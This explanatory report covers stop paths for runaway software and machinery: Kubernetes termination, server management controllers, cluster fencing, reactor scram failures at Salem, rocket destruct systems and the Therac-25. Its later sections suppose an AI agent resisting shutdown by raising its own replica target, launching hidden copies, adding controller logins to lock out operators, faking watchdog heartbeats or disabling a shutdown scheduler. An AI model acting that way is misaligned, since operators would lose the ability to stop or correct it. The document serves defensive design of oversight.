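1. The control plane records the request and a deadline, 30 seconds away by default. The pod's status changes to "Terminating".
2. The kubelet on the pod's node notices the change. If the pod's configuration includes a preStop hook, a task to perform before stopping, the kubelet runs it. The hook uses up part of the same 30 seconds, and the kubelet allows two extra seconds if it overruns.
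3. The kubelet has SIGTERM sent to the first process in each container. Meanwhile the control plane marks the pod as not ready, so that new traffic goes elsewhere.
4. When the deadline passes, any process still running in the pod receives SIGKILL.
5. The kubelet reports that the pod has ended, and the control plane deletes its record.

The program can delay this by at most the grace period, but the people who configure it have more influence. Whoever configures the pod can set a much longer grace period. The person who builds the container can replace SIGTERM with a different signal, including one the program doesn't respond to. An operator can override the grace period when deleting the pod. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, Kubernetes starts the full grace period again.

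A quirk of Linux makes many containers slow to stop. The kernel discards a SIGTERM sent to the first process in a container unless the program has a handler for it. A program without a handler would end immediately outside a container, but as a container's first process it keeps running for 30 seconds, until SIGKILL ends it. The delay occurs because the programmer forgot to write a handler, though an operator might suspect that the program is resisting shutdown.

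Kubernetes also has a forced deletion, in which the control plane removes the pod's record immediately, without waiting for the node to confirm that the program has stopped. If the node is reachable, the kubelet soon kills the program. If the network connection to the node has failed, the program may "continue to run on the cluster indefinitely", according to the documentation, although it no longer appears in any list. This is dangerous for a database, because Kubernetes may start a replacement with the same name while the original is still writing. The operator then has to find the original program and stop it on the node itself.

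### Killing a program three times

Suppose a company has a program that e-mails customers, and a bug makes it send the same message repeatedly. The company runs the program as a Kubernetes Deployment, which is meant for software that should run continuously, and has set the target to one copy.

The operator logs in to the node and kills the process with SIGKILL, which ends it immediately. The kubelet regularly compares what should be running with what is running. It detects that the container has stopped and restarts it at once, and the e-mails resume.

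When the operator kills the container a second time, the kubelet waits ten seconds before restarting it. More kills would lengthen the pause to 20 seconds, then 40, and eventually to a maximum of five minutes. The pause resets after the container runs normally for ten minutes. The number of restarts has no limit because a Deployment permits only one restart policy, "Always", which Kubernetes applies whether the program crashed or finished normally.

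On the third attempt, the operator deletes the whole pod. The program receives SIGTERM and ends within about 30 seconds. But the control plane stops counting a pod as soon as it begins to terminate, so it finds no copies where the target is one and creates a new pod, possibly on another node. The new copy may start before the old one has ended, so customers could briefly get twice as many e-mails. Because the pod is new, the restart pause that the operator had built up also starts over.

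Then the operator changes the target from one copy to zero. The control plane deletes the pod, which goes through the same steps as before, and this time nothing replaces it.

All three kills ended the program they were aimed at, and Kubernetes responded to each as intended. Its purpose is to keep services running when machines fail, programs crash or someone ends a process by mistake. The kubelet can't distinguish an operator's kill from an accident. A process ended by SIGKILL leaves exit code 137, whether an operator killed it or Linux did because it used too much memory. The system has no record that the operator wants the service stopped until the target changes.

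Amazon's virtual machines can behave in the same way. An Auto Scaling group keeps a chosen number of machines running. If an operator stops a machine in the group, AWS replaces it, because it treats any state other than "running" as unhealthy. The operator can keep the machines off by setting the chosen number to zero.

Software meant to run only once is easier to stop, but not entirely predictable. Kubernetes has a "Never" restart policy for it, but according to the documentation, a container can still run again unexpectedly if state is lost, for example when the kubelet restarts. A Job, which manages such tasks, also creates new pods when one fails, up to six times by default.

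### Whoever can write the target

Under an orchestrator, anyone who can change a service's target number of running copies can stop it by setting that number to zero, even without access to any node. An administrator with full rights on one node can kill every process there and still fail to stop the service. Turning off the orchestrator doesn't stop it either, because pods keep running while the kubelet is down.

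The cluster's target number of instances may itself be copied from a setting stored elsewhere. Many companies keep their cluster configuration in a shared repository, where colleagues can review every change, and use another program to apply it to the cluster. Suppose an operator changes the target from one to zero in the cluster but not in the repository. If the program also corrects differences between the two, it will change the target back to one. The operator then has to edit the repository or suspend the program. Each further layer of automation can move the setting that has to be changed up another level, so anyone who has to stop a service quickly needs to know where the highest one is.

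Most programs can't change targets themselves, because under the usual access rules the account that Kubernetes gives an ordinary pod has almost no rights over the cluster. But deployment tools and programs that adjust the number of copies to demand need permission to change targets, and AI agents that deploy software may hold similar credentials. Such a program could raise its own target after an operator lowered it, or start another copy under a name the operator isn't looking for. With the equivalent permissions in a cloud account, it could launch a new virtual machine or turn on termination protection for the one it already uses.

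The program can do this only while it is still running. After an operator sets the target to zero, the program has a grace period of up to 30 seconds in which it has been notified of the stop and still has its credentials. Even without a hostile purpose, a deployment tool instructed to keep a service available might restore the target automatically, as the repository program does. The stop path is in-band for any program with these permissions, even though it runs through a separate control plane and ends in a signal that no process can ignore.

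Operators can reduce the problem by revoking the program's permission to write targets before they change the target. The program still receives SIGTERM and 30 seconds to save its work, but the cluster rejects any attempt it makes to start a replacement. This works only if the operator can find every credential the program holds, including any for other clusters or cloud accounts, and if the program can't grant itself new ones.

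## Powering off a server without its operating system

An operator who can't trust anything running on a server can bypass all of it by switching off the electricity. In a data center, the operator can usually do this remotely. Most servers have a management controller that can turn them off, and some racks have power strips with remotely switched sockets.

### A second computer on the board

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor on the server's main board. According to TechSpot, it also has its own firmware, operating system and network address, so administrators can reach it when the server is frozen or off. They use it to restart machines, reinstall operating systems and monitor the hardware.

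The controller runs on standby power. ManualsLib's *Platform Management*, a manual for one server board, specifies a small 5-volt supply that is live whenever the server is plugged in. On that board, the controller also monitors everything that can trigger a power change, including the front-panel button and the clock's alarm.

Supermicro, a server maker, says one of its management cards can control the power either through the operating system or by electrically operating the reset and power buttons on the chassis. With the second method, a forced power-off amounts to holding down the power button, and it relies on the same kind of override circuit.

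The controller may also be able to disable the physical button. *Summary of supported IPMI commands*, from the AI chip maker Graphcore, includes an optional command that sets which front-panel buttons work. A controller setting could therefore stop the button from working for someone at the rack. Something similar happened to the server developers whose long press stopped working after the controller's software took over the button's wire.

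### From the command to the power circuit

Operators send commands to these controllers through two main standards. The older is IPMI, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, whose current version is more than twenty years old. Redfish, its intended successor, uses the same kind of encrypted web requests as a browser.

To force a server off through Redfish, the operator's tool sends a request to the controller's address with a user name, a password and the reset type "ForceOff". The controller checks the credentials and operates the power circuit, cutting power to the processor and memory without warning the operating system. The controller keeps running, so the server is in soft off and the controller can start it again.

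A successful reply to the request doesn't confirm that the server has powered off. In the example in Lenovo's *POST*, a guide to these requests, the controller replies with code 202 ("accepted") and describes a task in the state "New". Lenovo tells the user to wait five seconds and then read the server's power state. That reading, which comes from the controller instead of the operating system, confirms whether the server is off.

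Redfish has several other reset types. *OpenBMC State Management and External Interfaces* (Geissler, 2020), a design document for open-source controller firmware, gives the standard's definitions.

| Redfish reset type | What it does | Does stopping depend on the operating system? |
|---|---|---|
| GracefulShutdown | Shuts down in an orderly way, then powers off | Yes |
| PushPowerButton | Imitates a press of the power button | Yes, if the press is short |
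| ForceOff | Turns the server off immediately | No |
| ForceRestart | Stops the server abruptly and restarts it | No |
| Nmi | Interrupts the processor so that the system records diagnostic data and, typically, halts | Partly |

GracefulShutdown and ForceOff requests go over the same network to the same controller, but only GracefulShutdown depends on the server's operating system. Lenovo explains that graceful requests trigger the operating system's power-button action, and tells users to check the button settings there if nothing happens. If a Linux server is set to ignore the button, the controller could accept a GracefulShutdown request and the server would keep running.

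Command names can also mislead. Despite its orderly name, IPMI's "power down" doesn't shut down the operating system first, and the standard reserves it for emergencies. In Geissler's design, "PowerCycle" reboots a running server starting with a graceful shutdown, although the name sounds abrupt. An operator who needs a server to stop at once should choose ForceOff and test it beforehand on the same model.

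### Switched power strips

A switched power strip is a simpler device, with a network connection and a switch behind each socket. Turning off the server's socket cuts the standby supply as well as the main power, so the management controller also loses power, and no software on the server or the controller can prevent it.

The strip can report only that a socket is off, not that the server is off. Many servers have two power supplies plugged into separate strips so that they survive the failure of one, and an operator has to switch off both sockets. The operator also needs an accurate record of which sockets feed which server, because a mistake could leave the intended server running and turn off somebody else's.

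Power strips run their own firmware and can have security flaws like any other networked device. In August 2026, the network security company runZero listed Raritan power equipment among products with newly found vulnerabilities, along with controllers from most of the large server makers.

### How separate the controller is

The controller has its own processor and power supply, so it can work even when the server's operating system has crashed. However, a hostile program on the server may still be able to influence it through weaknesses in its firmware, its network or its local connection to the server.

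Neal Ziring of the US National Security Agency said, "The firmware in these controllers is highly privileged," when NSA (2023) released a guide to protecting them. He warned that intruders could use the firmware to control a critical server while bypassing the usual security tools. Administrators also tend to neglect it. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*, organizations maintain this firmware separately from everything else on the server, and many controllers don't work with an organization's normal system for managing user accounts.

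Some controllers have their own network port, while others share one with the server. Dell Technologies recommends putting controllers on an isolated management network with no internet connection. If a controller has to share the server's port, Dell recommends a VLAN, a virtual network that separates the controller's traffic from the server's on the same cable.

The local connection matters most for a stop path. A Dell guide copied on manualedistruzioni.it describes an interface through which software on the server communicates with the controller without using the network. This arrangement is deliberate, as the Redfish specification, DMTF's *DSP0266 1.19.0*, covers both in-band and out-of-band access. The local connection lets administrators read temperatures or set the controller's network address from the server itself.

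An ordinary program can't use this interface, because the operating system reserves it for administrators. A program with administrative rights may be able to send the controller some of the same commands as an outside operator. Depending on the controller's model and settings, these could include adding a controller account or disabling the front button. The controller is out-of-band for such a program only if somebody has restricted the local interface.

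### Flaws, warnings and repairs

In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management-controller software, that let attackers bypass the login remotely. On June 25 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that it was the first management-controller flaw on that list. NIST's record of the flaw, *CVE-2024-54085*, sets a deadline of July 16 and says to stop using the product if no fix is available.

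NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centers and built nine working attacks, according to *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. In September 2026, todb's *Lights Out* disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI.

Old weaknesses are also still common. In July, Network World reported that a scan by the security company Lava had found 36,872 controllers reachable over the internet through IPMI (Plumb, 2026). About two-thirds had a weakness published in 2013. In early August, TechRadar reported that runZero had counted 86,000 exposed controllers. Lava counted only controllers that exposed IPMI, which may account for much of the difference.

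An intruder who takes over a controller can turn the server off at any time, and may also be able to lock out the owner, who then can't shut it down remotely. These reports mostly concern attacks over a network, and they don't show that software on a server has blocked its own power-off.

The NSA and CISA mostly recommend routine maintenance: replacing default passwords, installing firmware updates, checking the firmware for tampering and putting controllers on a separate network. They advise doing this even for unused controllers, because someone may connect one by accident. Since June 2023, CISA's binding directive *BOD 23-02* has required US federal agencies to take server management interfaces off the internet or put strict access controls in front of them (CISA, 2023).

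A separate network protects the controller from most outsiders, but less reliably from the server it manages. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* announced a talk on how an attacker who controls a server can get into the management network through that server's own controller. To restore the separation, operators also need to restrict the local interface between server and controller, where the hardware allows it, and block traffic between controllers, which seldom need to reach each other. An operator's workstation still has to reach every controller.

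### AI agents with a power command

An AI agent doesn't need a security flaw to use a controller if an administrator gives it the password. Developers have published connectors for this, built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to tools. *Redfish MCP Server*, by the developer carlosedp, lets an agent turn servers on and off and manage the controllers' user accounts. A connector for Cisco servers, listed in Glama's directory of such tools, can power off the server or reset the controller, and its description includes a warning that immediate stops can cause data loss. Glama's *Redfish MCP Server* page covers a different connector, whose listed features are mainly for finding servers and reading their data.

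These tools show that the connection is easy to make, but there is no clear public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that data center operators have given AI agents this access to servers in regular use.

Letting an agent manage a controller's accounts is riskier than letting it switch the power. If an agent turns off the wrong server, an operator can turn it back on. But an agent that can manage accounts could remove the operator's access or create a second login that still works after the operator revokes the first. If the controller belongs to the agent's own machine, the operator's out-of-band stop is no longer independent of the agent. Operators can avoid this by giving the agent a read-only account and no access to its own machine's controller.

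### Fencing a silent server

Engineers who build high-availability clusters, groups of servers that take over one another's work, have long had to stop machines that don't respond. Suppose two servers can reach the same disk, but only one may write to it at a time. If the active server stops responding, it may have crashed, or it may have lost only its network connection and still be writing. Micro Focus' *Fencing* warns that starting the service on the second server could then easily corrupt the data. AWS describes a similar danger when it warns that data can still reach a disk after a forced stop.

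A server that has stopped responding may never receive a shutdown request, so the cluster uses fencing instead, also called STONITH ("Shoot The Other Node In The Head"). ClusterLabs, the community behind the cluster manager Pacemaker, defines fencing as making a server unable to run services "even when that node is unresponsive to cluster commands". The most common method is to cut the server's power.

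Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* distinguishes power fencing, which turns the server off through a management controller or switched power strip, from fabric fencing, which cuts the server off from a shared disk or the network. Fabric fencing protects the data but leaves the server running. If the runaway e-mail program could reach customers without using the shared disk, cutting off the disk might not stop any of its messages.

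Fencing is safe because its steps happen in a set order. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Server Fault Isolation with Pacemaker Node Fencing* describes how the healthy servers first form a quorum, normally a majority, and remove the unresponsive server from the cluster. They then fence it, and only afterwards move its services. Requiring a majority prevents two halves of a divided cluster from both taking over or turning each other off. The cluster waits for the power device to report success, because a reply from the server would prove little and may never come.

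Administrators can turn fencing off, but Red Hat warns that the cluster will then "simply pretend that failed nodes are safely powered off", and that some vendors won't support a cluster without fencing.

### Watchdog timers

Controllers and power strips are useful only if somebody can reach them over a network. A watchdog timer, which needs no network, is a hardware countdown that software on the server must restart at regular intervals. If the software freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the hardware resets the machine. The regular signal is called a heartbeat, as are the messages servers exchange to show that they are running. Like the scheme for AI chips that needs a message every minute, a watchdog stops the machine unless the signal keeps arriving.

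In a cluster, the software can be set to restart the countdown only while the server is in contact with a majority of the others, so the watchdog resets a server that becomes isolated. Red Hat also describes a "poison pill" arrangement, in which the healthy servers leave a message on a shared disk instructing the isolated server to reset. If that server is too badly broken to act on the message, the watchdog resets it.

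The watchdog sends no confirmation, so the other servers can only wait until the countdown must have ended. This is safe only if the settings are correct. If an administrator sets the watchdog to 60 seconds but the cluster to wait only 10, a replacement could start 50 seconds too early. If nobody switched the watchdog on, the cluster waits and then takes over from a server that may still be writing data.

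The program that restarts the countdown also has to check that the software being monitored is working. Otherwise it could send the heartbeat on time for days while the database next to it was frozen. A program with administrative rights might deliberately keep restarting the countdown or change its length, so the watchdog is in-band for that program. Because a watchdog normally resets the machine instead of leaving it off, the server must also be configured not to resume its old work when it restarts.

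| Device | What it depends on | How others know the server stopped | How the server's own software might interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Its firmware and network, and standby power from the server's supply | It reports the power state | Through the local interface |
| Switched power strip | Its firmware and network, and a correct record of the sockets | It reports that the sockets are off | Over the network, if it can log in |
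| Watchdog timer | Correct settings and a heartbeat that tests the right thing | They wait for the countdown to end | By continuing the heartbeat or changing the settings |

### One failover, second by second

Suppose three servers, A, B and C, form a cluster. A runs a shop's order database on a shared disk, B can take over, and C provides a third vote. They exchange heartbeats every second, and five missed heartbeats count as a failure. These times are illustrative, and real ones depend on the equipment and settings.

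| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A's connection to B and C fails. Its database keeps writing to the disk over a separate cable. |
| 5 s | B and C have missed five heartbeats. As two out of three, they have a majority and remove A from the cluster. |
| 6 s | B sends ForceOff to A's management controller over the management network. |
| 7 s | The controller accepts the request and begins a four-second electronic press of the power button. A is still writing. |
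| 11 s | A loses power. |
| 12 s | B reads A's power state from the controller, and it is "off". |
| 13 s | B connects to the disk and uses the database's log to repair unfinished changes. |
| 20 s | The database accepts orders again. |

If B had started its database at five seconds, as soon as it had removed A from the cluster, both servers could have written to the disk for the next six seconds. If it had started the database at seven seconds, when it received the controller's reply, the overlap would still have been four seconds. Waiting for the power state removes the overlap but leaves the shop without its database for a few seconds longer.

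If A stops responding because it has lost all power, B can't confirm that A is off. The controller gets its standby power from the same supply, so it fails too. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables both the server and the means of confirming that it has stopped. B's command gets no answer, but the same would happen if the management network had failed while A was still running.

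Administrators can prepare for this by making the power strips a second fencing method. When the controller doesn't respond, B switches off both of A's sockets and can then start the database, whether or not A was already dead. If the strips don't respond either, the cluster keeps waiting and the shop stays closed. An administrator can then go to the rack, make sure that A is off and manually confirm this to the cluster. Pacemaker doesn't check the confirmation, so an administrator who gives it from a desk because A seems dead can cause the corruption that fencing is meant to prevent.

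## Independent stop paths in machinery, reactors and rockets

A server and its management controller can fail together because the same power supply runs both. Engineers who build factory machines, nuclear reactors and rockets have dealt with shared weaknesses like this for decades, often after accidents. They must also consider whether cutting the power is safe.

### Stopping a machine with the power on

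IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power driving the moving parts.

| Category | What happens to the drive power | Can it serve as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once, and the machine coasts or a mechanical brake stops it | Yes |
| 1 | It stays on until the drive has brought the machine to rest, then goes off | Yes |
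| 2 | It stays on during the stop and afterwards | No |

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, says that a risk assessment determines which stop categories a machine needs. Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, but according to Eaton, another manufacturer, the motor then comes to rest uncontrolled, which can take a long time.

Suppose a heavy spindle is turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute. If the power is cut and it coasts evenly to rest over 60 seconds, it turns another 1,500 times, compared with 75 times if its motor brakes it evenly to rest in three seconds. Keeping the power on for those three seconds is much safer for someone whose sleeve is caught in the machine.

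A category 1 stop can fail because it depends on the drive, which may itself be faulty. Designers can add a separate timer that cuts the power after a few seconds, whether or not the machine has stopped. Cloud companies use the same arrangement when they force a stop after a grace period.

Emergency stops have their own standard, ISO 13850. An early edition, ISO (1996), requires "a single human action" to be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop overrides the machine's other commands, and the button stays in until someone releases it by hand, which must not restart the machine. The standard rules out category 2 stops because they leave the motor powered, so a fault in the controls could set it moving again.

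According to Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, an emergency stop is only a backup for guards and other protection, and it has to be available wherever someone might need it. It also works only if someone presses it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

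### Choosing a safe state

Before deciding how to stop a machine, a designer has to choose its safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm. Some machines need power to stay safe. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load if the current fails. A robot arm could also fall if it lost power, so many robots have brakes that electricity holds open and springs clamp shut when the power is lost, which puts the arm in its safe state.

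The order of shutdown steps can matter too. Feldgoise and colleagues mention the safety systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. If such a system turned off the cooling before stopping the reaction that needed it, the shutdown itself could cause an accident.

In many nuclear reactors, an electric current holds up the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Cutting that current drops the rods into the core and ends the chain reaction. But the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of what it produced at full power, so the reactor still needs power for cooling.

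### Salem's two breakers

Salem Unit 1, a reactor in New Jersey, had two circuit breakers in series on the power supply to its control rods. Opening either one would shut the reactor down. In February 1983 both failed to open, twice in four days.

*LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, describes both events. On February 22, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20 percent power when the water in its steam generators fell too low. The protection system correctly sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators had seen the water level falling and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Because the manual shutdown came so soon after the signal, nobody noticed that the automatic shutdown had failed.

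The plant restarted, and on February 25, at 12 percent power, the same thing happened. This time 25 seconds passed before the operators shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, put the delay at about 30 seconds and said that nobody could tell whether the earlier shutdown had been manual or automatic. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that the plant's owner re-examined a computer printout on February 26, after questions from NRC inspectors, and found that the breakers had failed on February 22 as well.

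Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment released a latch when its voltage disappeared, so a loss of power would shut the reactor down. The shunt trip needed current to open the breaker. Automatic signals went only to the undervoltage attachment, whereas the operators' switch triggered both devices. The latches stuck, so the automatic signals failed to open the breakers, but the manual shutdown succeeded because it also used the shunt trips.

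*Corrective Action Program Related to Reactor Trip Breaker Failures* (1983), by the plant's owner, PSE&G, says that tests found no fault in the logic that sent the signals. Dircks concludes that the main cause was wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. In 1974, after one of these breakers stuck at another plant, their manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended servicing them twice a year, but PSE&G's plant had no preventive maintenance program for them.

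More recent warnings had come in August 1982 and January 1983, when single breakers failed at Salem Unit 2. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. Both Unit 1 breakers opened correctly on February 20 but failed to open two days later.

Dircks also found problems with how operators learned that they had to act. The control room had more than twelve different alarm sounds, although the recommended limit was nine. The light that marked the first alarm in a sequence was supposed to be red but looked pink among the white ones. According to PSE&G, the emergency instructions had not told operators to shut the reactor down by hand based on that alarm.

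Neither event damaged the reactor, which was running at low power. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at about 0.23 percent for each event, assuming a one-in-ten chance that operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC fined the owner $850,000, its largest fine until then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

### The rules that followed

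The NRC first dealt with the breakers. Its *Issue 75* describes requirements from July 1983 that required Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. Plants also had to test their different shutdown devices separately and have a program for analyzing every unplanned shutdown before restarting.

A broader rule, 10 CFR 50.62, followed in June 1984. It deals with an "anticipated transient without scram", which means a foreseeable disturbance followed by a failure of the automatic shutdown. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, sets different requirements for different designs:

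- Every pressurized water reactor must have separate equipment that starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and shuts off the turbine.
- Pressurized water reactors by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, different system for dropping the control rods.
- Boiling water reactors must have another way of inserting the rods, a system that injects a neutron-absorbing solution, and equipment that stops the recirculation pumps.

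The rule requires the second rod system to be independent of the first, and of a different kind, all the way from the sensor's output to the point where it cuts power to the rods, so a backup that shared the first system's breakers would not qualify.

Westinghouse reactors such as Salem aren't required to have a second rod system. For them, the rule is mainly about limiting the damage if the rods don't drop. The NRC task force that studied Salem had wanted to add a second system to Westinghouse plants too. According to NRC minutes of a 1983 meeting, W. Kerr asked how that would address a problem that the task force itself blamed on poor maintenance and management. The question was fair, because a second system can be neglected just as the first was. But the two are less likely to fail at the same moment if they use different mechanisms. At Salem, the shunt trips worked even though the latches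 beside them had stuck.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* calls the rule "too little, too late". Regulators first raised the problem in the mid-1960s, and by 1984 other measures had reduced the danger.

### How often two channels fail together

Two breakers may not be much safer than one unless their failures are independent. If each breaker fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000.

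Suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a missed service. The probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other nine-tenths are still independent, so each channel fails on its own with a probability of 0.009, and both do so by coincidence with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. In total, the pair fails with a probability of 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands, which is almost eleven times as often as if all the failures were independent.

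| Design, with each channel failing once in 100 demands | All channels fail together |
|---|---|
| Two channels, no shared failures | Once in 10,000 |
| Two channels, a tenth of failures shared | Once in 925 |
| Three channels, a tenth of failures shared by all | Once in 999 |
| Two channels, a hundredth of failures shared | Once in 5,050 |

Adding a third channel of the same kind makes almost no difference, because the shared failures disable it too. Cutting the fraction of failures that are shared from a tenth to a hundredth makes the pair more than five times less likely to fail. Engineers reduce that fraction by using channels that work on different principles, which they call *diversity*, and by giving the channels separate power, locations and maintenance.

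The shared fraction, which engineers call the beta factor, is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Before Salem, breakers of this kind had stuck at several plants, but only one at a time, so someone counting only those events might have concluded that joint failures were negligible.

### Manual controls in a digital control room

Software makes this problem worse because two computers running the same program contain the same bugs, whereas two mechanical latches wear at slightly different rates. When US nuclear plants began replacing analog protection systems with digital ones, the NRC worried that one error could disable every channel at once. Dorman (2022) notes in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that analog systems raise less concern because they don't rely on software or combine as many functions.

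In 1993 the Commission therefore decided that main control rooms must have displays and manual controls independent of, and different from, the digital safety system. Operators use them to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat from the core, maintain the coolant supply, and isolate and protect the containment building around the reactor.

The NRC's staff had wanted these controls hardwired, meaning connected by dedicated wires. According to a later NRC document, the Commission treated that as general guidance to apply case by case. A manual control may therefore contain software, as long as it is unlikely to fail from the same cause as the main system.

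In 2022 the staff proposed relaxing another part of the policy by letting companies use risk estimates to justify leaving out a second automatic system. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the same flexibility for the manual controls, but the staff disagreed. Dorman argues that without independent controls, operators could not perform the critical functions by hand if a shared fault disabled the digital system.

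The Commission approved the new policy, with changes, in May 2023. The final text, in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023), keeps the requirement for independent manual controls but lets an applicant propose something else if the plant's design provides "a commensurate level of safety". This gave the industry some of the flexibility that the staff had opposed. The NRC published the staff's detailed instructions for reviewers, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity*, in 2024.

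In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much larger revision of its licensing rules. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the revision would let companies propose alternatives to many fixed requirements without applying for an exemption.

This flexibility depends on good estimates of how often digital channels fail together, and these are scarce. Dorman says experience is too limited for anyone to calculate the probability with confidence, so the staff would accept only cautious upper limits. Liu and Ma (2026), in a report for the NRC, still list common-cause failure among the challenges of assessing digital systems. A separate manual control is useful in such cases because its value doesn't depend on knowing the exact probability that the channels will fail together.

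### Destroying a rocket in flight

A rocket that veers off course may have to be destroyed before it reaches a populated area. Most large rockets launched from the United States carry a flight termination system for this, which usually uses explosive charges to rip open the fuel tanks or otherwise end the thrust. The safe state for a rocket is wreckage falling into an area that the authorities have already cleared.

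In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket by radar and by the data it sends back. If the rocket crosses a set boundary, the officer sends a coded radio command. The rocket carries two receivers with separate batteries, and either can set off the explosive charges that destroy it. The command doesn't pass through the flight computer, which may have sent the rocket off course.

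This arrangement still depends on the ground equipment. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron about four minutes after launch because they had lost the rocket's tracking data. Rocket Lab later found that a contractor had set up ground equipment incorrectly and that nothing was wrong with the rocket. The officials had followed the right rule, because without tracking data they could not tell where the rocket was heading.

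Autonomous flight termination systems move the decision to destroy a rocket from the ground to the rocket itself. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first relied on one in February 2017. Dedicated computers calculate the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compare it with boundaries loaded before launch, and fire the destruct charges if the rocket crosses them. A broken radio link therefore can't prevent a necessary stop or trigger an unnecessary one.

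The drawback is that software now makes the decision, and no one can correct a badly drawn boundary during the flight. Engineers accept this because the software is separate from the program that steers the rocket, is much simpler, and doesn't change after launch. The older system was independent because it was separate from the flight computer, and the autonomous version keeps that separation.

Even when a stop system triggers correctly, its hardware must be powerful enough to stop the machine. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the autonomous flight termination system detonated its charges after the rocket lost control, but the rocket held together for about 40 more seconds. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight.

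### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited replaced independent safety hardware with software in its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it would hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

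Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine was still adjusting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the program missed part of the change. A counter that could only go up to 255 caused another accident, in Yakima, Washington. Every 256th increment returned it to zero, and the program skipped a safety check.

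The confirmation also failed. The first patient in Tyler received roughly 100 times the intended dose, but the beam had overwhelmed the sensors, so the display showed an underdose. The machine paused with an error message. The operator, who had seen many harmless error messages, pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

The older Therac-20 provides the best evidence that the missing hardware mattered. A physicist later found the Tyler bug in its software too, but there the error only blew fuses, because the protective circuits shut off the beam. The manufacturer eventually added a hardware circuit to the Therac-25 that could shut off the beam without the software.

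### How far the comparison with AI holds

If two ways of stopping an AI agent both rely on the same administrator account, they can fail together, as Salem's two breakers did. A third that uses the same account would add almost no protection. Operators should test each stop path separately. After a real stop, they should find out which part of the path worked before they restart anything. Salem's staff failed to do this on February 22.

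A safe state is harder to define for an agent than for a reactor. Engineers know before they build a reactor what condition it should be in after a shutdown. For an agent halfway through moving a company's database, the right condition depends on the task, and halting it abruptly could leave the data fragmented. Perez adds that stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere.

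The calculation with two channels also assumes that the system being stopped cannot interfere with its own stop path, which may not be true of an AI agent. Salem's latches stuck because they were worn and dry, and the reactor had no way to make them stick. An agent with enough permissions could act on its stop path. If it did, the path would be most likely to fail when operators needed it, and a thousand successful tests would be weak evidence that the next real stop would work.

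Diversity wouldn't be enough either, because an agent could disable two completely different channels if it had access to both.

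## Whether an AI agent would interfere with its own stop signal

An agent that can reach its own stop path won't necessarily interfere with it. Most system administrators could disable the power button on their employer's servers, and hardly any do. Since about 2015, researchers have used mathematical models to work out when an agent would have a reason to interfere, and they still disagree about how much those models prove. An agent can also break a stop path without having a reason to.

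### Accident, by-product and motive

An agent can block its own stop signal by accident, just as a careless script could. Suppose it is testing software on the same cluster that runs the service for receiving stop commands. It might start ten thousand jobs and overload the service, so that an operator's request to stop it times out. Or, while tidying a settings file, it might delete the line that lets the operator log in.

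Suppose an agent's task is to keep a website online. It finds a scheduled program that sometimes shuts down the site's processes, including the agent itself, and disables that program as it would any other cause of an outage. If the operator relied on that program to stop the agent, they can no longer stop it that way. The interference was a by-product of the task, and the agent would have done the same to protect any other process.

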